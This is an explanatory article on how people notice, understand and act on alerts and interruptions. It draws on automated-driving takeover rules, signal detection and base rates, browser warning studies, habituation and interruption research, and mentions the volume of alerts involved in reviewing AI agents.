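# How people respond when an AI system warns or interrupts them

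## What an alert asks of a person

An alert is a signal from a machine that something may need a person's action. Smoke detectors, cockpit warning systems, hospital monitors, security software and cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey all produce alerts. Designers of many such systems accept that the machine will sometimes fail or meet a situation beyond its limits, and they rely on a person to respond to the alert and keep the system safe.

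Suppose a driver in slow motorway traffic is reading e-mail on a phone while the car steers and keeps its distance. The driver is allowed to look away from the road until the car reaches roadworks it cannot handle. Then a symbol lights up behind the steering wheel, a tone sounds, and the driver has to take over. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes a system of this kind for German motorways at up to 60 km/h. The driver may edit e-mails or stream a video but must stay ready to resume driving. If the driver does not respond, the car makes a controlled stop.

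*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for takeover requests, which are alerts for the driver to resume control from an automated driving system. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts the main forum for vehicle standards. A request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. The car keeps driving during the request. Within four seconds the request must become more insistent and include a vibration or similar physical cue. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request started unless there is a severe failure. At 60 km/h a car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds. The car must also shut off any film or e-mail on its own screens as soon as the request begins, but this requirement does not cover the driver's phone.

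### The steps of a response

Several things have to go right before the takeover request does any good. The car has to detect the roadworks, or at least detect that it can't handle the situation. The driver has to notice the signal, then turn eyes, hands and thoughts from the e-mail back to the road. The driver also has to believe that the request is worth obeying, and then take the right action before time runs out. A quick response can still be wrong, such as swerving into an occupied lane within two seconds. Because each step depends on the ones before it, the whole process can be unreliable even if each step is fairly reliable.

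The steps also compete for time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, distinguish alarms that a person can check against other information from alarms that a person can only obey or ignore, such as a remote smoke detector or an icing alert in a cockpit. A driver can check an alert by looking through the windscreen, but this leaves less time for the next step.

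A machine can observe only part of what an alert asks of a person. Under Regulation 157, the car may hand over control once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and the car has confirmed signs of attention, such as a gaze directed at the road or the mirrors. Grip and gaze are good evidence that the driver has noticed the request and put down the phone, but much weaker evidence that the driver has understood what is wrong. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), a companion rule for driver-assistance systems, acknowledges that present monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task.

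### Partial and conditional automation

The driver with the phone is using conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. At this level the driver may do other things but must take over when asked. Under partial automation, Level 2, the car also steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. The two can feel similar to the driver, but the alert serves a different purpose in each. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to recognise every situation in which it needs to return control, so its driver is entitled to wait for the signal. A Level 2 driver who waits for a signal is misusing the car, because the driver is responsible for spotting hazards and automation failures, and an alert may never come.

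According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW planned to drop its Level 3 system from the 7 Series in spring 2026, two years after introducing it, and Mercedes-Benz had shelved its own; both turned to Level 2 systems. China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and was preparing a second batch the following autumn, as Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reports.

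### Hits, misses and the threshold

Detection, the machine's own step, can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real problem that triggers no alert, and a false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong. The two correct outcomes are a hit, which is an alert for a real problem, and a correct rejection, which is silence when nothing is wrong. These terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how any observer tells a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

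Nearly every detector makes both kinds of error because hazards and harmless scenes can produce similar sensor readings. Suppose the detector combines its readings into one score for how much the scene resembles a hazard, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Real hazards tend to score higher than harmless scenes, but a dim, distant hazard may score lower than an overpass that returns a strong radar echo. Lowering the threshold catches more faint hazards but also sets off more alerts for overpasses, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better sensor or algorithm that separates the two groups of scores more clearly can reduce both errors at once.

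In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe simulated a detector that warned student pilots about aircraft on conflicting courses. At a neutral threshold, it caught 36 of 46 conflicts and wrongly flagged 10 of 34 harmless passes. In a second experiment, with a lower threshold, it caught 42 of 46 and wrongly flagged 16 of 34. The lower threshold reduced misses by six but added six false alarms.

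The best threshold for an alert depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually set it low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. The balance changes when the machine acts by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes such a case. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control on the Ford model that the board investigated does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The same car's collision warning activates at a lower level of certainty than its automatic emergency brakes, because a needless chime does less harm than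 a needless emergency stop.

In March 2024, one of these Fords, travelling at 72 mph under partial automation in Philadelphia, struck a stationary car and pushed it into another; two people died. The combined radar and camera system had detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to request emergency braking. The software requested a collision warning only within the last 0.2 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about six and a half metres. The NTSB could not establish whether the warning reached the driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The response failed at its first step, because the warning would have come too late even for a sober and attentive driver.

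When the threshold for issuing a warning is lower than the threshold for acting automatically, the system handles the clear cases itself and people receive a larger share of the doubtful ones.

### How many alerts are true

The person who hears an alert does not know the hit rate or the false alarm rate, and neither figure answers the question that matters at that moment: how likely is it that this alert is true? The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true:

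positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

It depends on the base rate, which is how often the real problem occurs among all the cases the system checks. With the base rate written in, the formula becomes:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If one case in 1,000 is a real event, a detector that catches 99% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases would produce the following results over 100,000 cases.

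| | Real event | Harmless case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 miss | 98,901 correct rejections | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 are true, or about 9%. A detector that sounds 99% accurate therefore raises about ten false alerts for every true one. This happens because there are so many more harmless cases than real ones that 1% of the harmless cases is a larger number than 99% of the real ones.

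The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would help far more than detecting more real events. A perfect hit rate would raise the share of true alerts only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. The share also depends on how common real events are. If the same detector were used where one case in ten was a real event, about 92% of its alerts would be true. In their laboratory experiments, Manzey and colleagues varied how often the critical event occurred to produce alarm systems whose alarms were right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time.

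So a detector's test results can be a poor guide to what its users will experience. In Wickens and Colcombe's simulation, more than half of the passing aircraft were real conflicts, and 78% of alerts were true at the neutral threshold. If only one in every 1,000 passes were a conflict, and the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than three alerts in 1,000 would be true.

Responding to alerts can be sensible even when most of them are false. In the worked example there are about ten false alarms for each hit, so answering every alert is the better policy if ignoring a real event does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless response. Many hazards easily meet that condition. Even so, people may find it hard to keep responding after ten false alarms in a row.

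### Compliance and reliance

The bottom row of the table shows that when this detector gives no alert, it is wrong once in 98,902 cases. A person who works with it therefore has to doubt an alert but trust the absence of one almost completely.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance means taking the required action when an alert sounds. Reliance means neither acting nor checking while no alert sounds. The driver in the opening example complies by taking the wheel at the tone and relies on the system by reading the phone until then. Conditional automation permits such reliance within limits. Partial automation forbids it, but drivers may drift into it anyway. According to UNECE Regulation 171, this is because the better an assistance system performs, the more likely its driver is to trust it and supervise it less.

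In principle, false alarms make people less likely to respond to alerts (compliance), while misses make them less willing to leave the machine unwatched (reliance). Lowering the alert threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so it should reduce compliance and increase reliance. Experiments only partly support this, because in some of them false alarms reduced reliance too.

### From conventional automation to AI

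Much of the evidence on how people answer alerts comes from conventional automation, such as cockpit displays, hospital monitors and driving simulators in which the experimenter decided in advance when the alert would sound. Few of these systems involved AI in the current sense. The findings about people can still apply to AI, because participants responded to a signal, the task it interrupted and a record of past alerts that had proved true or false, rather than to the detector's inner workings. Manzey and colleagues similarly assume that operators can learn from experience roughly how often alarms are right, but not the technical properties of the system behind them. A neural network that produced the same signals with the same errors would put its user in the same position.

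Findings about conventional alarms may not apply to AI systems whose alerts are of a different kind. A conventional alarm is a tone or a light with at most a few levels of confidence, and Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a third level to a two-level alert. A language model can explain in writing why it raised an alert, which gives the person something to check. This may help a great deal, but a fluent explanation can also make a false alarm convincing or a true one easy to argue away. People may also learn less from experience with AI alerts. Someone who has worked with a fixed alarm for a year has a fair idea of how reliable it is, but an AI system's alerts can vary with context and change with a software update, so last month's record may not describe this month's alerts.

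The other likely difference is volume. If the detector in the worked example checked 100,000 actions by AI agents in a day, it would raise 1,098 alerts, 99 of them for real problems. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each alert would need a little over nine hours to get through them.

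## Noticing and understanding the warning

Researchers often use the communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model, developed by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues, to find where a warning fails. In the version that Wogalter (2002) presents, a warning starts from a source and travels through a channel, such as a screen or a loudspeaker. The person then has to attend to it, understand it, hold beliefs that fit it, feel motivated to act, and act. A problem at any stage can keep the warning from working. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, divide attention into two steps, in which people switch their attention to the warning and then keep it there while they take in the content.

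The Philadelphia crash in the previous section was a failure at the source, since the car requested its warning too late. Web browsers provide examples of failure at nearly every stage, and *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies that show failures in the channel and in attention. Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people fake shopping e-mails that led to fraudulent sites. The fraud succeeded with 90% of the people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which did not interrupt them, and with 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning. It fooled nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eyes of 16 people as they browsed normally, and none of them looked at the padlock icon that marks a secure connection. When Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 people a warning that they had to answer, 15 quickly clicked through without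 reading it, and only one person could later describe its content.

People who read a warning may misunderstand it. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe earlier participants who mistook a warning about an insecure connection for a message about cookies, spyware or antivirus software. Others had beliefs that led them to dismiss the warning. One thought that nothing bad could happen on a Mac, and six interviewees thought they could ignore such warnings on bank websites because banks have good security. People may also lack the motivation to heed a warning. In one laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. People can also need help with the last stage, acting on the warning. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a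 study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, one participant chose the safe button only after her mother had read out the names of both buttons.

### Sound, sight and touch

Each warning channel has its own weakness. A message on a screen can carry detail and stay there until someone reads it, but a person who is looking elsewhere will miss it. A sound reaches people wherever they are looking, though noise or another alarm can drown it out. People can feel a vibration in a noisy place, but only if they are touching the seat or wheel that vibrates, and it carries very little information. Combining channels, as the UNECE rule for takeover requests does, makes up for some of these weaknesses and can also affect how quickly a driver takes over.

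A signal can also convey how serious a problem is before the person knows what the problem is. The psychologists Judy Edworthy and Elizabeth Hellier studied how sounds do this. Listeners generally judge a sound to be more urgent when its pulses come faster or its pitch is higher, so a designer can assign the most urgent-sounding alarms to the most urgent events. Otherwise, an alarm for a minor fault may distract someone from a serious one.

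Screen designers can also use colour to show how reliable a warning is. Felt and colleagues kept red backgrounds for Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, which were nearly always right, and used a grey background for a warning that was more often a false alarm. Google (2024) later divided Chrome's download warnings into two tiers, "suspicious" and "dangerous", based on an AI system's verdict about the file and its confidence in that verdict. The tiers differ in icon, colour and wording. Google reports that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly after the redesign. The redesign also gave the warnings more space and clearer text, so the tiers may not account for all of the improvement.

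People can fail to notice a clearly audible sound, even a loud and urgent one, when something else has their attention. This is called inattentional deafness. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues have studied it in flight simulators by sounding an alarm while pilots were busy with a difficult landing. Some pilots neither reacted to the alarm nor reported hearing it. Operators are often busiest during an emergency, so testing whether people can hear a tone while they sit quietly and wait for it doesn't establish that they will notice it when it matters.

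### What browser users did

The largest field measurements of how people respond to warnings come from computer security. Akhawe and Felt used data from Firefox and Chrome to record about 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013, all of which users could bypass. Malware warnings were for sites that spread malicious software, and phishing warnings for sites that trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm who was at the other end of an encrypted connection, which could mean that an attacker was intercepting the traffic or that a server was badly configured.

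The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the page:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These figures surprised researchers, most of whom no longer expected users to heed warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, more than half of participants had typically clicked through SSL warnings, but many of those warnings were older designs, and people in a laboratory have little to lose. Outside the laboratory, users heeded most of the warnings they saw for five of the six warning types. The sample was not perfectly representative, since it included only people who had agreed to share data, and the Firefox SSL figure came from about 11,000 warnings shown to users of a pre-release version.

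Clicking through a warning can be the right decision. Many SSL warnings were false alarms, and the browsers' data could not distinguish people who ignored the warning from people who correctly judged the site to be harmless. Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false, so the ideal click-through rate for them was close to zero.

Some of the causes of the gap between the two browsers' SSL click-through rates have nothing to do with attention. Chrome gave users no way to continue to certain sensitive sites, such as PayPal, so its rate excluded those cases. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and continued to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.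 The number of clicks seems to have mattered less. Firefox users had to click three times to get past the SSL warning and Chrome users only once, but 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third, which suggests that most people had made up their minds at the start.

Of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, which is too short to read a paragraph. Those who turned back took longer, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds. Still, some users took in part of the message. Chrome's main text named the specific problem with the certificate, and people clicked through 81.8% of the warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the problem in a later dialog box, and there the type of problem made little difference to what people did.

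Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the technical details. Users will probably also skip an AI system's written explanation of an alert if they have to click a link to see it.

### Obedience and understanding

Felt and colleagues rewrote Chrome's SSL warning to help people understand the danger or, failing that, at least turn back. The old text referred to certificates and security credentials and required about an eleventh-grade reading level. The new text, written at between a sixth- and seventh-grade level, was titled "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details.

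To test understanding, the team collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys that showed a picture of a warning. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking e-mail. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the e-mail, and the only alternative was that the computer might get malware. With the old text 37.7% answered correctly, and with the new text 49.2% did, which is about the rate expected from random guessing. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the user ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% picked the correct answer, bank statements, under either text, while more than 60% picked "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Respondents did better at judging when an attack was likely. Under both texts, they correctly rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site. Banks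 seldom misconfigure their servers, so a warning on a bank's site is less likely to be a false alarm.

The team then changed the design as well as the words. The button for going back became bright blue, and the link for continuing became plain grey text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because it makes the recommended choice obvious even to someone who reads nothing. They compared four versions in a month-long experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group. Adherence, the security field's word for compliance, means here that the user did not continue to the site:

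| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The clearer text, which slightly improved understanding, raised adherence by only 1.2 points. The new layout with a grey background added another 26 points, and this gain did not depend on understanding. The yellow background, which the team had expected to help, did worse than grey. When Google released the grey version to all users in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

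Both browsers and the web have changed since these rates were measured. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of Chrome page visits over encrypted connections rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. But some people still obey warnings without understanding them. Malkin and Egelman (2018) note in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that better designs had led more people to heed warnings, though many still did not seem to understand them. In the 2026 study of adults with disabilities, five participants chose "Back to safety" at a warning about an insecure connection. One of them had said she would click the link to continue, and when the researchers asked what the link did, she did not know. Another said he would accept a warning about an unsafe site if it were green.

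Obeying a browser warning without understanding it is often enough, because leaving the page is nearly always safe and causes little inconvenience. A design that steers people to the safe button protects them whether or not they know what a certificate is. The same method would do much less for a driver who receives a takeover request, because braking is right in some situations and dangerous in others, so the driver has to understand the road ahead. Steering people towards one choice also works against them when the alert is false, because they have no way to tell that it is.

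### What repetition does

A warning that people notice and understand on the first day may get much less attention a month later. This weakening response to a repeated signal is called habituation, and it can happen without any decision to ignore the signal. The brain compares each new signal with its memory of earlier ones and responds less when they match. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further after that. According to the review *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), brain imaging has also found stronger habituation to security warnings than to images of ordinary software.

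To test whether attention to warnings recovers overnight, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each person saw each of 40 warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed. They might gain a symbol or a red background, or jiggle or zoom as they appeared. On average, people's eyes paused at 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to make up for the decline, which was slower for the polymorphic warnings.

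People who look less at a familiar warning might still recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. To test this, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had been told to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or recording sound at any time, and they had passed a quiz on the list. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, about a third of which contained a forbidden permission.

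Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings changed refused 76%. Changing the appearance therefore prevented about two thirds of the decline. In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted, each further warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and about 1.2% with the changing one, so the changing design slowed habituation by more than half but did not stop it. The researchers did not test whether the advantage lasts beyond three weeks.

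The students who installed risky apps suffered no harm, so they may have stopped believing the warnings rather than stopped noticing them. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that the apps were equally harmless for both groups, yet adherence fell much less in the group whose warnings changed. A loss of belief alone would not easily explain that difference, although it could have contributed to the decline in both groups.

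Habituation can also spread from one signal to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the notification and the warning looked and felt alike, and fatigue did not explain it. A later paper with the same main title (2025) found the same pattern in two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. People can be deeply habituated to a warning they have never seen, even if they could tell it apart from a notification when asked. Giving the warning a different look, or requiring a different action to answer it, reduced the effect. This is a reason to give an AI agent's rare, dangerous requests a different approval box from its routine ones.

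The other remedy is to show fewer warnings. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt examined how long a browser should remember that a user has chosen to ignore a warning. Eight major browsers had four different policies. They argue that repeating a warning the user thinks is a false alarm makes the browser less trustworthy without making the user safer. Chrome's developers applied similar reasoning when they planned to warn all users, from October 2026, before a first visit to a public site without encryption. Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly. In a trial that Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

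Some evidence suggests that such low numbers help. Most Chrome users in Felt and colleagues' data saw at most one SSL warning a month, and adherence to the redesigned warning hardly changed in the months after its release. The students in the app experiment saw nearly five warnings a day, and with the fixed design their adherence fell by 32 points in three weeks. The tasks and people differed too much for a strict comparison, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of similar alerts a day is much closer to the students' situation than to the Chrome users'.

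## What an interruption does to the task in hand

Most alerts reach people who are busy with something else. To respond, they have to leave that task, deal with the alert and then return to what they were doing. *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) names two delays in this sequence. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task, like the few seconds a phone rings before someone picks it up. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interrupting task and the person's first action back in the original one.

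In an experiment on the resumption lag, the time people take to restart a task after an interruption, 96 students played a planning game that involved supplying simulated tanks with fuel and ammunition and choosing targets. The computer interrupted them 30 times in an hour, each time making them identify contacts on a radar screen for 30 to 45 seconds. The students normally clicked every 1.9 seconds during the game, but their first click after an interruption took 3.8 seconds. The extra 1.9 seconds would hardly matter in an office, but a car at 60 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time.

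An interruption can also make people lose their place, which may do more harm than the delay. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes how air traffic control interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist. The crew never went back to the checklist and took off without setting the flaps. They mistook the resulting trouble for a sudden change in the wind, and crashed.

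### Memory for suspended goals

The most influential explanation of these effects is the model that Altmann and Trafton (2002) set out in *Memory for goals*. They treat a goal, such as "check the flaps next", as an ordinary item in memory. Each item has a level of activation, and the mind retrieves whichever item is most active at that moment. Activation rises each time the person brings the goal to mind and falls as the goal gets older:

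activation = ln(n / √T)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, *T* is the time since they formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. A goal that is four times as old must have been brought to mind twice as many times to be equally active.

Older goals compete with the current one, so a person must briefly strengthen a new goal before it can guide their actions. Altmann and Trafton estimate that this takes one to two seconds in a puzzle where a new goal comes up about every seven seconds. During an interruption, the suspended goal fades while the person strengthens the goals of the interrupting task. By the end, the old goal is no longer the most active, so the person needs a cue to retrieve it, such as a half-typed line or a finger left on a checklist. The cue works only if the person connected it with the goal before leaving and sees it, or thinks of it,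 on returning.

Later experiments support several of the model's predictions. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. In puzzle experiments by Hodgetts and Jones (2006), people resumed faster if they could prepare before the switch, and more slowly if the visual cues changed while they were away.

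The evidence on how much preparation people need is weaker. In the tank game, some students could still see the game during the interruption lag, while the screen went blank for the others. Seeing the game made a statistically reliable difference when the lag lasted eight seconds, but not when it lasted two or four. Even then, the longer lag seems to have slowed down the students with the blank screen rather than helped the others. If the model is right, though, an alert that immediately covers the whole screen is a poor design for a task that someone has to resume, because it takes away both the cues and the time to use them.

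### Errors after a few seconds

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still make people lose their place. They taught 300 students a seven-step task, with one step for each letter of UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. After L, the student went back to U. The screen never showed which step came next. About every six steps, the computer replaced the task with a box in which the student had to type two or four characters.

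A sequence error means doing the wrong step:

| Interruption | Average length | Errors on the first step afterwards | Errors on later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four characters | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Two characters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions caused about one extra sequence error for every 25 interruptions, and the shorter ones about one for every 43. The error rate was back to normal by the second step after an interruption.

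Once the students had picked the right step, they answered it correctly as often as before. They hardly slowed down, taking 3.0 seconds instead of 2.7 after the longer interruptions and no extra time after the shorter ones. Someone who has lost their place may therefore carry on at normal speed, with no sign to themselves or anyone else that something is wrong.

Fading memory can't fully explain these errors, because the shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step of the task. Altmann and colleagues propose that paying attention to one step makes the next one easier to recall, and that even a brief shift of attention disrupts this process. They also suggest that many earlier experiments found delays rather than errors because the screen often showed enough information for people to work out where they had left off, which took time but kept them accurate. A visible record of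 completed steps could have the same benefit in real work.

### Interruptions on hospital wards

Westbrook and colleagues (2010), in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, looked for similar effects in real work. Observers watched 98 nurses at two teaching hospitals in Sydney prepare and give 4,271 doses of medicine. The observers recorded interruptions of any kind, not just alerts from machines, along with procedural failures such as poor hygiene. The researchers compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

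The nurses were interrupted during 53% of the administrations. With no interruption, 69.6% of administrations had at least one procedural failure and 25.3% had at least one clinical error. With three interruptions, the figures were 84.6% and 38.9%. In the statistical analysis, procedural failures rose by 12.1% and clinical errors by 12.7% with each interruption. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruption to 4.7% with four. More experienced nurses made just as many clinical errors as less experienced ones.

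The evidence that interruptions increase clinical errors is weaker than it looks. The clinical error rate calculated from the study's counts is 24.7% for interrupted administrations, slightly below the rate for uninterrupted ones. The increase appears in the statistical analysis and among the roughly 175 administrations with three interruptions. The pattern is clearer for procedural failures, which occurred in 78.6% of interrupted administrations and 69.6% of uninterrupted ones.

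An observational study like this also can't show that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated dose for a very sick patient takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions and more opportunities for mistakes. A chaotic afternoon on the ward could also increase both interruptions and errors. The study adjusted for differences between nurses and between hospitals, but only interrupting nurses at random could rule out every explanation of this kind. The UNRAVEL experiment did control when the interruptions came, but its errors had no consequences for anyone.

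Interruptions do little harm to some tasks. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports an experiment in which interruptions had no overall effect on the quality of people's choices, perhaps because people remembered enough of what they had already learned. McFarlane cites research in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks but worsened it on complex ones. Interruptions seem to do the most harm when people have to keep their place in a sequence or hold a lot in mind.

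### Four ways to time an interruption

A designer who can't avoid interrupting people can still choose when to do it. McFarlane distinguishes four methods, using the example of an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents search for information that might affect its mission. In immediate interruption, the operator must deal with an agent's alert at once. In negotiated interruption, the agent signals that it has something to report and the operator decides when to look. In mediated interruption, another program picks the moment, for instance by estimating how busy the operator is. In scheduled interruption, alerts come at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

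To compare the methods, he had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in three different places, to reach safety. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, 80 small matching tasks also arrived. The diplomats kept falling while a matching task hid the game.

| Method | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
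| Immediate | Quickest response to the interrupting task, and few left undone | Most switches between tasks, most wrong key presses and least accurate matching |
| Negotiated | Most diplomats saved, and few wrong key presses | Slow response to the interrupting task, and more left undone |
| Mediated | Efficient play, and few interrupting tasks left undone | Slower response than with immediate interruption, at moments players could not predict |
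| Scheduled | Fewest switches, and predictable timing | Fewest diplomats saved, slow response and more interrupting tasks left undone |

McFarlane concludes that negotiated interruption is the best general choice, unless small delays in starting the interrupting task are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better. Of the 36 participants, 17 liked the negotiated method best, but nine ranked it third or last. He cautions that the experiment used two unrelated tasks in a laboratory, so the results may not carry over to work in which the tasks depend on each other.

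He also noticed, though he did not test it statistically, that some players seemed to keep the game running in their heads while it was hidden. When it came back, they moved straight to the next falling diplomat, while others had to look over the whole screen again to work out what was going on. The same problem arises with traffic or a patient's condition, which can change during an interruption, but not with a document, which stays as its writer left it.

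### Waiting for a break

The mediated method depends on finding a good moment to interrupt. Brian Bailey, Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz did much of the research on this, studying people working at computers. Bailey and his colleagues found that interruptions annoyed people less when they came between two parts of a task than when they came in the middle of a part. When Iqbal and Bailey built software that held notifications until a break between parts, people were less frustrated and responded to the notifications faster. This fits the memory-for-goals model, since someone who has just finished a part has less to remember.

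Good timing also helps people respond correctly to the alert itself. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension should not have, then scanned their brains while they accepted or rejected permission warnings. People disregarded what they had learned 22.9% of the time when the warning appeared while they were trying to remember a seven-digit code, 8.8% of the time when it appeared just after they had recalled the code, and 7.4% of the time when they had no code to remember. Waiting until the memory task ended therefore prevented nearly all of the additional errors.

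Scans showed that the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in retrieving facts from long-term memory, was less active when the warning interrupted the memory task. People with a larger drop in activity also tended to have a larger rise in wrong responses. These results suggest that people knew the rule but could not bring it to mind while busy, though with only 24 people the evidence is not conclusive.

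Jenkins and colleagues then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test, an online experiment with 856 people. A message from Chrome asked for permission to remove unwanted software. For some participants it appeared at a natural break, such as after a video or while a page was loading. For others it appeared at a bad moment: 74% of people about to close a window ignored it, as did 79% of those watching a video and 87% of those copying a confirmation code. People paid more attention to the message at the natural breaks.

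Timing is also a problem for AI assistants that offer help unasked. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers try different versions of a coding assistant. The programmers worked more efficiently when the assistant offered help on its own than when it waited for a request, but the unrequested help also disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the assistant showed where in the code it was active and what it was working on, which gave the programmers some notice of an interruption.

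### Alerts that cannot wait

All of these methods except immediate interruption delay the alert or let the person delay it, which is safe only if the problem can wait. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish a request to remove unwanted software, which can wait until a video ends, from a warning about an insecure connection, which has to appear before the user sends a password over it. Horvitz and colleagues proposed a compromise called bounded deferral, in which the computer waits for a break but delivers the alert after a set time if none comes. That time limit can be long for a software update but has to be very short for a takeover request.

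How long an alert can wait also depends on whether the machine can safely stop in the meantime. A coding agent that pauses before deleting a file can usually stay paused until its user finishes a paragraph, but a car approaching roadworks at 60 km/h keeps moving, so its alert may not be able to wait even for the driver to finish a sentence.

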